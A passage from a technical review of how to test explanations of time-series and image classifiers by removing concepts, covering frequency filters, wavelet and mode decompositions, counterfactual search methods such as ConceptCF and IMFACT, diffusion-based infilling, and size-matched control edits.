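Durgam, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *CaMBRAIN*, used such a filter to test a network that detects epileptic seizures in EEG. They removed one frequency band at a time from the test recordings and ran the trained network again. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random seizure segment above a random non-seizure segment. Removing delta (here 0.5–4 Hz) lowered the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.766. Removing theta lowered it to 0.906 and removing gamma (30–75 Hz) lowered it to 0.900, while removing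 alpha or beta changed it by 0.002 or less.

Durgam and colleagues attribute everything except the delta result to variation between training runs. That variation is a doubtful benchmark, because they compared a single trained network with itself on the same recordings. The delta result is large, but it may reflect how much the filter changed the recordings rather than the network's use of delta activity. Slow activity usually makes up much of an EEG's power, so the delta filter probably altered the recordings most, and the researchers ran no matched control edit to test this explanation.

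A band-stop filter also removes the aperiodic background activity in its band, which some networks use. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) reports that networks rely on this activity more in some tasks than in others. Filters can also distort activity at nearby frequencies. According to *The PREP pipeline*, filters meant to remove 60 Hz interference are often 10 Hz wide or more and significantly distort activity between 50 and 70 Hz.

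Narrow filters remove less of the neighbouring activity but cause more ringing, which is ripples around sharp events. A sharp spike contains all frequencies, so removing 8–12 Hz also subtracts the part of the spike in that band, a short 10 Hz burst centred on the spike. Suppose a recording sampled 100 times a second has a one-sample spike of height 20. An ideal zero-phase filter for 8–12 Hz adds a ripple that reaches 1.5 at 0.05 seconds before and after the spike, which is larger than the 10 Hz wave in the invented signal. A spectrum of the whole recording would show no power in the band, but a classifier that looks at short stretches could still find an apparent oscillation there.

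The ends of a recording act like sharp events too, so *IFCN-endorsed practical guidelines for clinical magnetoencephalography (MEG)* recommends filtering the continuous recording before cutting it into segments. One of the filters in *EEG is better left alone* spans about 1.7 seconds. If a tester applied a filter of that length to the 2-second invented signal, only about the middle 0.3 seconds would be free of edge effects.

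In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) use a band-stop filter to remove a band from one EEG channel, then apply integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight path from the filtered signal to the original. They interpret the total as the change in the model's confidence if the band were removed. This total equals the model's output for the original signal minus its output for the filtered one, so running the model on each signal would give the same number. Their account of the results mentions band-power features instead, so it is unclear which calculation produced their maps.

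For healthy people in a depression dataset, Ma and Wang found positive contributions from alpha at the back of the head, and they take the agreement with known physiology as validation. This agreement makes the explanation plausible. They tested the faithfulness of their channel and time rankings by masking channels and time segments, but they did not mask frequency bands.

### An early test that kept one band

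In *A deep learning architecture for temporal sleep stage classification*, Chambon, Galtier and colleagues (2017) trained a network on ordinary sleep recordings to assign each 30-second segment to one of five stages: wakefulness, REM sleep and three depths of non-REM sleep, N1 to N3. They then did the reverse of a removal test by filtering out almost everything except one frequency band and comparing the network's predictions with the original labels. They adapted this test from a technique in image recognition in which researchers cover part of a picture and watch the output.

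With only the delta band left (0.5–4.5 Hz), the network labelled every segment N2 or N3, the stages in which slow waves occur. With only the alpha band left (8.5–11.5 Hz), it mostly predicted wakefulness, which agrees with the rules human scorers follow.

These results show which stage the network associates with each band in isolation, but not whether it needs alpha to recognise wakefulness in a complete recording, where muscle activity or eye movements might be enough. The inputs were also very unusual, and the network had to choose one of the five stages even if an input barely resembled its training data. Keeping only the 10 Hz wave of the invented signal would discard 90% of its power, while removing that wave discards 10%. To test the explanation "awake because of alpha", a tester would remove only the alpha from recordings that the network labels as wakefulness.

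### Wavelets and empirical mode decomposition

A Fourier transform of a whole recording is poorly suited to rhythms that come and go, because its waves span the entire recording. The discrete wavelet transform uses short waves, so a tester can remove a burst without changing the rest. With three levels, it splits a signal x into a slow approximation A and three details, x = A + D₁ + D₂ + D₃, where each detail covers half the frequency range of the one before. At 100 samples per second, D₁ roughly covers 25–50 Hz, D₂ 12.5–25 Hz and D₃ 6.25–12.5 Hz. The tester cannot move these limits to 8 and 12 Hz without resampling the signal.

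The frequency limits of the components are also blurred. With the wavelet used in ConceptCF (a Daubechies wavelet with six vanishing moments) and the ordinary form of the transform, about 14% of the power of the 10 Hz wave goes into D₂. Setting D₃ to zero leaves a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of about 0.14. It also creates a 15 Hz wave, absent from the original signal, with an amplitude of about 0.35, because the components contain by-products that cancel only when all the components are added together. The edit therefore exceeds the limit of 0.05 set for the invented signal.

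Empirical mode decomposition splits a signal into modes without using fixed frequency limits. It draws one smooth curve through the signal's peaks and another through its troughs, subtracts their average, and repeats until the remainder swings evenly around zero. That remainder is the first and fastest mode. The algorithm subtracts it from the signal and starts again, which yields slower and slower modes and finally a residual trend. The method assumes no wave shape, which *Automatic decomposition of electrophysiological data into distinct nonsinusoidal oscillatory modes* presents as an advantage for brain rhythms because they are often not sinusoidal. Removing a mode can remove a rhythm together with its harmonics, whereas a filter for the fundamental frequency would leave the harmonics in the signal.

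The main danger is mode mixing, in which one mode contains several rhythms or one rhythm spreads over several modes. In an EEG example from *Localization of Active Brain Sources From EEG Signals Using Empirical Mode Decomposition*, the first mode contained an 8 Hz rhythm, a 10 Hz rhythm and noise, so deleting that mode to remove one rhythm would also remove the other. *Distinct EEG functional network alterations in Parkinson's disease and multiple system atrophy* describes an alpha rhythm split between the fourth and fifth modes and leaking into the third, so deleting only the fourth would leave part of the rhythm in the signal.

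Adding artificial sinusoids during the decomposition helps separate rhythms. In the Parkinson's study, sinusoids at six frequencies from 3 to 65 Hz gave five usable modes that matched the standard bands. But the tester must choose those frequencies, and *Rhythmic stimulation elicits multiple, concurrent neural responses* notes that no formula determines how many modes to extract.

### ConceptCF

ConceptCF searches for counterfactuals by changing concepts instead of individual time points. A function d splits a signal x into concepts, and a function h puts it back together. Jutte and colleagues require x = h(d(x)), so splitting and rebuilding an unedited signal must return the original. Otherwise the classifier's output could change even when no concept has been altered.

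They try three decompositions:

- The Fourier version groups the coefficients into bands of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the invented signal, the fourth band would run from bin 14 to bin 29, or 7 to 14.5 Hz. The published formula, applied to all 200 bins, would put mirror bin 180 in the eighth band, so a program has to take care to edit the two together.
- The wavelet version has one approximation and three details.
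- The human-centred version uses the C-SHAP formula, with its trend, bias, scale and frequency components.

The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. It starts with 50 copies of the nearest unlike neighbour, the training example from a different class that is most similar to the input, and randomly alters all but one. It adds random noise to single numbers, such as the scale, and replaces whole sequences, such as the low-frequency component, with similar ones from the training data. It occasionally restores a concept to its value in the original input.

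The algorithm then scores candidates higher for confidence in the new class, closeness to the original, few altered concepts and resemblance to the training data, and much lower if the predicted class has not changed. The best two candidates go into the next generation unchanged, and the others come from combining and altering good candidates. The search ends after 100 generations, or after 15 without improvement.

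In the demonstration, the input was an accelerometer recording that the classifier labelled "Walk", and the target was "Sit". The human-centred version reached "Sit" by lowering the scale and shifting the bias, which Jutte and colleagues interpret as smaller movements and a different sensor orientation. In the paper's abstract, the scale increases instead, but the demonstration has a worked result, and a lower scale makes more sense for someone sitting down.

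Jutte and colleagues evaluated the method on up to 100 recordings from each of five datasets. The human-centred version gave these averages:

| Dataset | Confidence in the new class | Root mean squared change | Share of concepts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense (movement) | 0.933 | 0.189 | 0.288 |
| CBF | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.283 |
| Coffee | 0.643 | 0.060 | 0.179 or 0.262 |
| ECG200 | 0.857 | 0.316 | 0.200 |
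| GunPoint | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.330 |

The paper gives two different values for Coffee. With six concepts, these shares amount to between one and two altered concepts per counterfactual. Compared with five other methods, ConceptCF tied for first on closeness and number of changes, and ranked second on confidence and plausibility. The comparison of the number of changes favors ConceptCF because the researchers counted concepts for it but time points for some of the other methods. A change of scale counts as one concept, even though it can move every point in the signal.

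### IMFACT

*IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the modes of empirical mode decomposition. Its algorithm finds the input's nearest unlike neighbour and decomposes both signals. It then replaces the input's modes with the neighbour's corresponding modes, one after another, and queries the classifier after each swap until the prediction flips. The input keeps its own residual trend throughout.

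The researchers tested IMFACT on two datasets, vibrations from healthy and faulty machines and wingbeats of different fruit-fly species. They tried 19 configurations on each, varying the order of the swaps and the number of neighbours that supplied modes. All 38 had a 100% success rate. In a comparison on 50 test recordings per dataset, IMFACT succeeded every time, while the rival method Glacier succeeded on all the vibration recordings but only 36% of the wingbeat recordings. On the vibration recordings, however, Glacier's counterfactuals were less than half as far from the originals as IMFACT's.

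The swaps changed at least 99.9% of the time points in every configuration because they act on oscillations. A correct removal also changes most time points, though a smaller share. For example, taking the 10 Hz wave out of the invented signal changes 160 of its 200 values.

The paper contradicts itself about which configurations work best. Its abstract recommends choosing modes by their variance, but in the results this strategy is the slowest and produces the largest changes. The conclusion also mentions a strategy that failed on the vibration data, although the results section reports no failures. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter more here. Modes with the same number in the two signals may represent different physical processes because of mode mixing, and they have no direct evidence that the modes correspond to what the classifier uses.

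### Searching for a flip and testing a claim

ConceptCF and IMFACT search for any change that flips the class. Suppose someone claims that a classifier flagged a signal because of its 10 Hz oscillation, and ConceptCF finds that lowering the scale changes the label to "normal". This result doesn't test the claim about the oscillation. The search selects whichever change scores best, so the classifier may also depend on the oscillation.

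A flip is also weak evidence when the method would have produced one anyway. Jutte and colleagues prove that ConceptCF always succeeds, because its first generation includes the nearest unlike neighbour, which already has a different class and can be replaced only by a better candidate that also flips the prediction. IMFACT has no such proof, but after it has swapped every mode, only the residual trend of the original is left. High success rates are useful for someone who wants a counterfactual, but they are not evidence about whether a particular concept matters, because the methods would find flips whatever the classifier relied on.

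The third problem is that a swap both removes and adds material. Imagine a classifier that labels a signal "normal" if it contains a 12 Hz wave and flags it otherwise. It ignores 10 Hz waves completely. The nearest unlike neighbour of the invented signal might have a 12 Hz wave where the invented signal has its 10 Hz wave, so a method that swaps modes would exchange one for the other:

| Signal | 10 Hz wave | 12 Hz wave | Output |
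|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | Flagged |
| 10 Hz wave removed | No | No | Flagged |
| 10 Hz wave swapped for the neighbour's 12 Hz wave | No | Yes | Normal |
| 12 Hz wave added | Yes | Yes | Normal |

The flip came entirely from the new wave, but someone who saw only the swap would conclude that the 10 Hz wave had caused the flag.

An earlier EEG method has the same difficulty. In *Pioneering EEG Motor Imagery Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, Yin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a network that distinguishes imagined left-hand from right-hand movements using spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time. They replaced patches of the network's internal representation of one recording with patches from a recording of the other class until the prediction flipped, which took 2.08 replacements on average. The replaced patches lay mostly around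 the alpha band, which they take as a sign that the network uses meaningful features. But each replacement also added a patch from the other class, so the flips cannot show whether the network needed the alpha activity it replaced.

### Turning the methods into a removal test

The decompositions themselves are still useful. A tester can keep the functions d and h from ConceptCF, or the modes from IMFACT, and discard the search:

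1. Fix the method of removal in advance, along with the concept's definition.
2. Decompose only the signal under test, without a neighbour from another class.
3. Set the part that holds the concept to zero, leave every other part as it was and rebuild the signal.
4. Query the classifier once with the edited signal, and record the output whether or not it differs from the output for the original.

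For the invented signal, d is the Fourier transform, the concept is the pair of bins 20 and 180, and h is the inverse transform. With empirical mode decomposition, the tester should select modes by their measured frequency, not their index. If an alpha rhythm is split between two modes, the tester must remove both. If a mode contains two rhythms, the tester needs a better decomposition before continuing.

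As with the choice of definition, trying several filters and reporting the one that changes the output would turn the test into a search for a flip. Search methods can still suggest which concept to test, and the tester can then write down the claim and check it on recordings that the search did not use.

Rescaling a signal after removing a wave can change the waves that remain. Chambon and colleagues, for instance, scaled every 30-second segment of each channel to a variance of 1 before passing it to the network. If the tester removes the 10 Hz wave from the invented signal and then rescales the result this way, the 1 and 32 Hz waves end up about 5% larger than in the rescaled original. The tester can avoid this by removing the wave after rescaling or by reusing the scaling factor from the original.

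### Checking the edited signal

The tester should first check the pair of functions that split and rebuild the signal. Running them without an edit should return the same values and the same classifier output. If it does not, the decomposition itself is changing the signal. The tester should then inspect the edited signal before looking at the classifier's output for it.

The tester next checks the concept, whose measured amount must fall below the limit set in advance. This check should use more than the measurement that guided the removal. For example, zeroing bins 20 and 180 guarantees that a Fourier transform will show nothing at 10 Hz, but autocorrelation can reveal a rhythm that survives in its harmonics, and spectra of short stretches of the signal can reveal ringing.

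Klug and Kloosterman's software automatically checks whether cleaning has removed too little or too much. It compares the power around the target frequency with the surrounding spectrum. A remaining peak means the cleaning was too weak, and a new dip means it was too strong. The software then adjusts its settings and tries again, giving priority to correcting excessive removal. A tester can do the same as long as the adjustments depend only on the spectrum and not on the classifier's output.

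Finally, the tester subtracts the edited signal from the original and examines the difference, which should contain the named oscillation and nothing else. One summary of its size is distortion, the sum of the squared differences divided by the sum of the squared original values. For the invented signal, the edits compare as follows:

| Edit | 10 Hz amplitude left | Effect on the rest | Distortion |
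|---|---|---|---|
| Zero bins 20 and 180 | 0 | None | 0.098 |
| Zero bin 20 only and keep the real part | 0.5 | None | 0.025 |
| Zero wavelet detail D₃ | 0.14 | Adds a 15 Hz wave of amplitude 0.35 | 0.085 |
| Keep only the 10 Hz wave | 1 | Removes the 1 and 32 Hz waves | 0.902 |

The wavelet edit has lower distortion than the correct removal, even though it leaves some of the 10 Hz wave behind and adds a new wave, so low distortion does not show that an edit is clean. The tester therefore has to check the target and the rest of the signal separately. Here, that means confirming that the 10 Hz amplitude is at most 0.05, that the 1 and 32 Hz waves still have amplitudes of 3 and 0.4, and that no other frequency has appeared.

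## Removing a concept with a generative model

An epileptic spike, a dog in a photograph and a heartbeat's T wave (the low bump after the main spike in an electrocardiogram) each occupy particular time points or pixels, and no frequency band isolates them. Removing one leaves a gap. If a tester fills the gap with zeros, the classifier receives a flat stretch or a black patch unlike anything in its training data, and its output may change for that reason alone. A generative model can fill the gap with something realistic, but what it fills in depends on its own training data.

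### The conditional autoencoder of 2019

Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to estimate the causal concept effect. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a second network, the decoder, turns a latent vector back into an image. In the conditional version, both networks also receive the image's class and a label for the concept. Ideally, the latent vector carries everything about the image except its class and the concept, and changing the concept label changes only the concept in the decoded image.

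They tried two estimators. The first uses only the decoder. It decodes a random latent vector twice, once with the concept label on and once with it off, and averages the difference in the classifier's score over many such pairs. The second encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's scores for the original and generated images.

They checked both against effects they could compute exactly. Besides the coloured bars, they used photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with a cut-out object pasted in a fixed position.

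| Images | Known effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars: 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars: 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms: object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Rooms: object in 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| Rooms: object in 60% and 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 |

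The decoder-only estimates are all close to the true effect. But a removal test on a particular input needs the second estimator, which recovered only about half of the effect in some cases and a tenth of it in one. Part of the error may come from comparing a real image with a generated one, since anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce also affects the score. Replacing the real image in the comparison with a version decoded with its label unchanged would avoid this.

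The second estimator did better on other datasets. On coloured digits, both estimators were within 0.005 of the known effects, which were below 0.1. On photographs of celebrities, the true effect of blonde hair was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from another generative model. The second estimator was within 0.01 of that model's estimate, although both generative models could have the same fault.

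Goyal and colleagues also proposed two diagnostic checks. Using the class itself as the concept should produce a large effect, and using a random label should produce none. On the digits, the class produced an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the random label produced 0.003. They caution that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right, and that the autoencoder may draw cars whenever the label specifies bicycles. The random-label check cannot detect that problem, because a random label isn't correlated with anything.

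This estimator is now mainly of historical interest. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, note that variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images and that diffusion models have become the standard. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in many small steps, so it can turn noise into a realistic image or signal.

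### CausalConceptTS: filling a segment of a time series

*Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) uses diffusion models to alter time series. Its method, CausalConceptTS, defines a concept as a set of segments, and a mask assigns every time step in every channel to exactly one concept. For an electrocardiogram (ECG), the concepts are six parts of the heartbeat, including the P wave, the QRS complex (the main spike) and the T wave. Where experts have not defined any parts, a clustering algorithm groups similar stretches of the data into concepts.

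To measure the effect of the T wave on a classifier that detects heart attacks, the method works as follows:

1. Take a patient's recording and delete the T waves, keeping everything else.
2. Fill the gaps with a diffusion model trained only on heart-attack patients.
3. Fill the same gaps with a second diffusion model trained only on healthy people, the baseline class.
4. Run the classifier on the filled recordings and average its scores for each kind of filling.

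The fillings are random, so Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff generate 40 samples per recording, although the averages settled after about 15. The effect for that recording is

log₂(average score with original-class filling) − log₂(average score with baseline-class filling)

If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the effect is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2. The effects are then averaged over all recordings of the class. This average counts as significant if its 95% interval, estimated by resampling the test set 1,000 times, excludes zero.

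They compare this with a method that fills the segment without regard to class. It uses one diffusion model trained on all the data, and takes the logarithm of the original's score minus the logarithm of the average score for the fillings. Such a model bases its fillings on the rest of the recording, which may reveal the class, so it may put back much the same T wave that the tester deleted. The T wave will then seem unimportant even if the classifier uses it. A model trained only on healthy people is more likely to draw a healthy T wave.

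In their toy example, the effect varies between signals only when the fillings are class-blind. Each signal is a sine wave with an amplitude between 0 and 2, and the classifier's score is half the amplitude. Signals with an amplitude of at least 1 are positive, and amplitudes are spread evenly within each class. Positive fillings score 0.75 on average and negative ones 0.25, so the class-based effect is log₂ 3, or 1.58, for every signal. (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff average the logarithms and get 2.) If 80% of the signals are positive, class-blind fillings score 0.65 on average, so the effect is −0.24 for a positive signal with amplitude 1.1 and 0.47 for one with amplitude 1.8.

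Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff call this change of sign within a class unnatural. But the class-blind number is the correct answer to a different question: whether this signal's amplitude gives it a higher score than a typical signal would get.

### Results for drought, heart attacks and schizophrenia

They tested both methods on three classifiers. The third column gives each classifier's AUROC. The fourth shows how distinct the concepts were, measured by the AUROC of a second classifier that identified a segment's concept from six simple statistics, such as its mean and length.

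| Task | Concepts | Classifier | Distinctness of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought in the coming week, from six months of 18 weather variables | Five clusters | 0.894 | 0.745 |
| One type of heart attack or healthy, from a 12-lead ECG | Six parts of the heartbeat | 0.972 | 0.929 |
| Schizophrenia or healthy, from a 16-channel EEG | Four microstates (brief patterns of activity across the scalp) | 0.967 | 0.825 |

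The paper shows the effects as colours on a map, without numerical values, so only their direction and significance are clear. For drought, precipitation had the largest positive effect with class-based filling but a negative effect with class-blind filling.

For the ECG, the QRS complex had a positive effect with both methods in leads II, III and aVF, three of the standard views of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors look for abnormal spikes in these leads after this type of heart attack. But the T wave in lead III had a positive effect with class-based filling and a negative one with class-blind filling. The P wave had positive effects in leads I, II and III with class-based filling. With class-blind filling, its effect was positive only in lead II and negative in lead III.

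For schizophrenia, the class-based effects of the four microstates matched earlier clinical studies better overall. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff knew of no earlier work on the effects in single channels.

The results show that the choice of filling can reverse an effect's direction, but not which direction is faithful to the classifier. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff favour the class-based results because these agree better with meteorology and medicine. This assumes that the classifiers learned the true relationships, but a classifier can be accurate for other reasons, so the agreement mainly makes the explanations plausible. The drought clusters are also labelled only with letters, so they are barely concepts in the sense of patterns people can name.

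### What CausalConceptTS cannot remove

The mask stays fixed while the filling changes. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff give the example of left bundle branch block, a heart condition that widens the QRS complex. A healthy filling has to occupy the same wide interval, so the edit cannot restore a normal width. They suggest combining neighbouring segments. They acknowledge that putting healthy material into a patient's recording creates mixtures that the diffusion model never saw in training.

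Like ECLAD-ts, the method cannot separate oscillations that run through the whole recording. A mask for the 10 Hz wave in the invented signal would cover all 200 values and leave the diffusion model no original values to work from. A short burst could be masked as a segment, but the diffusion model would also replace everything else in that interval.

The method also replaces a concept instead of removing it. The edited recording still has a T wave, now a healthy one. The result shows whether the classifier responds to differences between the classes' T waves, including differences nobody has named, but not whether it needs a T wave. As with the 12 Hz wave in the swap example, the output may change because of what the edit adds.

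A tester could get closer to removing some concepts by training the diffusion model on data without them. To remove epileptic spikes, for example, the tester could train the model on spike-free stretches of EEG from both classes. This would not work for the T wave, because every ordinary heartbeat has one.

The generator's settings can also affect the results. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff tried a single diffusion model that received the class as an extra input. Strengthening that input increased the measured effects but produced unrealistic ECG signals with huge spikes, so they chose a separate model for each class.

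### Removing concepts from photographs

An image-editing model can remove an object or texture from a photograph by following a written instruction. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-Image-1 to remove 41 concepts from photographs. They paired each concept with a class, such as stripes with zebras or grass with golf balls, and used 50 photographs per class. They instructed the model to remove the concept completely and change the rest of the image as little as possible. They then ran four standard image classifiers on the original and edited photographs.

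The study mainly tested whether artificial pictures can replace real ones as examples of a concept. It measured each concept's importance with Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that also estimates how much a concept contributes. After a concept was removed, its importance fell by 0.031 on average when real pictures defined it, and by 0.013 to 0.016 when artificial ones did. Most changes were close to zero.

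In photographs where the concepts lost more importance, the classifier's probability for the correct class also tended to fall more, with a rank correlation of 0.656. Astolfi and colleagues take this as evidence that the removal worked. But an edit that damaged the whole picture could lower both numbers, and they report no separate check that the concept was gone or that the rest of the image was intact.

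Some of their concepts, such as the stone in stone walls, the glass in beer glasses and the roundness of golf balls, also cannot be removed without destroying the object. If a classifier no longer recognises a stone wall that has no stone, we learn little about which features it uses.

### Regenerating what a video detector sees

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) tests detectors that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. An encoder usually turns the video into lists of numbers called features, which the detector takes as input instead of pixels. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev edited these features.

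During training, a vision-language model described each video as a graph that links agents to actions and actions to outcomes, for example a police officer to an arrest and the arrest to a restrained person. One network learned to predict this graph from the features and compress it into a vector. A diffusion model then learned to reconstruct the features using that vector.

They deleted every chain that led to an outcome and regenerated the features from a partly noised copy of the originals. They then compared each detector's performance on these features with its performance on features regenerated from the complete graph. As a control, they deleted the same number of nodes at random.

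On one dataset, UCF-Crime, they tested six detectors with features from an encoder called CLIP. Regenerating the features with the complete graph changed the AUROC, measured over video frames, by at most 0.3 points out of 100. The deletions had these costs:

| Training of the two networks | Outcome chains deleted | Same number of random nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 4.23 to 6.78 | −1.45 to 1.13 |
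| Generator also trained to make the edits differ | −2.10 to 42.81 | 9.56 to 42.48 |
| Neither network trained to make the edits differ | 0.23 to 2.22 | 0.30 to 1.00 |

With the main method, deleting outcome chains lowered every detector's performance more than random deletion did. The random deletions changed the features about as much, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

The second row shows how a generator can spoil a test. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev also trained the diffusion model to push the edited features away from the originals, the detectors reacted to the unfamiliar features regardless of which nodes were missing. One detector lost 42.48 points after random deletions and none after outcome chains were deleted.

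The last row shows that the effect disappears unless the graph network is trained to give a graph a very different vector when its outcome chains are removed. This training singles out outcomes and uses labels marking which videos contain an anomaly, so it may partly cause the contrast with random nodes.

The size of the effect also depends on how much noise the regeneration starts from. The drop from deleting the outcome chains was at most 1.09 points at a low noise level and at least 10.79 at a high one. The chains also depend on which vision-language model produces them. The links that two models found in the same video matched little better than links from two different videos of the same kind of event.

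D'Amicantonio and Bondarev interpret the score change as dependence on the content the graph describes, "and not as the removal of a concept". They also replaced nodes with ones from unrelated videos. This lowered the scores of five of the six detectors more than deletion did, with drops of up to 37.52 points.

### When the generator changes other concepts

The main danger is that a generator learns the same correlations as the classifier. In the earlier case, the 10 and 32 Hz waves tend to occur together, and the classifier relies only on the 32 Hz wave. A generator trained on the same data may remove both waves when used to remove only the 10 Hz wave. The classifier's output would then change, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the 10 Hz wave.

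Editing tools can remove other features along with the named concept. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an attempt to remove a pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, from a chest X-ray while keeping the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. An existing tool that chooses the area to edit often included the drain, and also missed parts of the pneumothorax. A classifier that relied only on drains could therefore appear to use the pneumothorax.

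A generator can also fail to make the edit. Oueslati and colleagues trained a diffusion model on celebrity photographs, where women almost never have beards. When they used it to add beards to women's faces, a separate classifier detected the change in only 1.27% of cases. A rival method succeeded in 74.83% of cases, but with visible flaws. Oueslati and colleagues present the failed edits as faithful to the data. In a removal test, such failures would be a fault, because the output of the classifier being tested would stay the same even if it used the concept. When they changed women's faces to men's, the model also removed makeup but kept long hair, which some men in the photographs had.

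Written instructions can also fail to keep a concept out of an image. *ASPIRE* (2023) reports that an image generator asked for a dog sled without a dog often produces a dog anyway.

Counterfactual searches can also mix concepts when their edits follow the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest (*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, 2026). If the classifier relies on correlated attributes, a single edit can change hair colour, gender and makeup together. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the broader objection that using one opaque model to explain another makes it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator.

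Correcting the generator helps only partly. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) reports an experiment on face images in which sex and hair colour were strongly linked. The correction aimed to give each sex the same mix of hair colours as the whole population, and it reduced the distance between the images and that target by roughly 40–50%.

### Checking a generated edit

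A tester should use an independent detector to measure both the target concept and other concepts that often occur with it. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) describes three suitable checks. Effectiveness measures whether the intended attribute changed, as judged by separately trained predictors. Composition measures whether the image stays the same when the generator runs without an edit. Minimality measures whether other attributes stayed the same.

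No single check is enough to show that a generative model has removed a concept. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image gets a perfect score for composition. Such a model also gets a perfect score for reversibility, another common measure, even though it removes nothing.

The detector, like the generator, can confuse correlated concepts. Both the benchmark and *Causal-Adapter* (2025), a later editing method, use predictors trained on the observed data, with all its correlations. A pneumothorax detector trained on ordinary X-rays may respond to the chest drain, and would then indicate that the pneumothorax had been removed when only the drain had. Training the detector on data in which the two concepts occur separately is safer. For time series, a written operational definition of the concept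 can replace the trained detector.

If a concept has a location in the image, the tester can also check where the image changed. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) edit the objects and attributes that vision-language models mention when explaining their answers. One program finds the object in the image and another traces its outline. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline change and fewer than 30% of those outside do. They retry each failed edit once, which succeeds for about a fifth of them, and exclude the rest.

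Two people independently judged 128 of these edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 89.8% and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. However, an edit can pass the check even if nearly a third of the background changes, and a change inside the outline doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

People who check edited images need specific questions to answer. In *Towards Causal VQA* (2019), a generative model removed objects that were irrelevant to a question about a picture, and annotators judged whether the original answer was still correct. In 91% of cases, all the annotators agreed that it was, but this doesn't show that the rest of the picture was unchanged. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes a more detailed procedure for edits that change a person's apparent sex. The people checking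 an edit use guidelines based on ten facial attributes to judge whether the right ones changed and the other features stayed the same.

A cardiologist could check whether the T wave in an edited ECG has changed as intended and whether the neighbouring waves look unchanged. But a classifier may respond to faint traces that the generator leaves in the signal and that no cardiologist would notice.

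## Ruling out effects of the edit itself

Suppose the tester removes the 10 Hz wave, confirms that the other waves are intact and finds that the classifier's output has changed. The explanation predicts this change, but the edit itself could also have caused it in two ways. The classifier might react to any edit of that size. Or the edited signal may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the output may have changed for that reason. Control edits can help distinguish these causes from the effect of removing the concept, but only if they match the removal in size, to test the first cause, or in how unlike the training data the edited signal is, to test the second.

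### Matching the size of the edit

Filtering out delta activity may have reduced the seizure detector's performance most only because that filter altered the recordings most. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much differences in edit size can matter. They studied features inside neural networks, not a classifier's output, so their figures do not show whether any prediction would change.

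The researchers used three foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. CBraMod and REVE were trained on EEG, but DINOv3 was trained on images, so it received each recording as a picture of channels against time. Using three public EEG datasets and three depths in each network gave 27 configurations. For each configuration, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. These units are called latents, and researchers often name them after concepts. In this study, 32 latents were active at a time, and the researchers measured how often each latent j was active, fⱼ.

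Cao and colleagues filtered out 8–12 Hz, and separately 30–34 Hz as a control edit, and compared the average changes:

R = meanⱼ |fⱼ(8–12 Hz removed) − fⱼ(original)| / meanⱼ |fⱼ(30–34 Hz removed) − fⱼ(original)|

The ratio averaged 7.33 and was above 1 in all 27 configurations. The alpha filter also moved the recordings between 3.4 and 8.3 times as far from the originals, depending on the dataset, and removed between 12 and 57 times as much spectral energy, so the ratio is weaker evidence that the networks represent alpha activity than it first appears.

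The researchers therefore weakened the larger edit in every trial until the two had the same distortion D, the squared difference divided by the squared size of the original. They took the smaller of the two distortions, D*, and blended each filtered version x′ with the original x:

x(λ) = (1 − λ)x + λx′, where λ = √(D*/D)

Blending multiplies the difference from the original by λ and the distortion by λ², which is why the formula has a square root. The smaller edit has a λ of 1, so it keeps its full strength.

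After matching, the mean ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42 and the median was 1.24, with 19 of the 27 configurations above 1. Most of the apparent preference for alpha had gone, and what remained was uneven. These are the averages over the three depths:

| Network | BCI-IV-2a | Mental arithmetic | Imagined speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| REVE | 1.62 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
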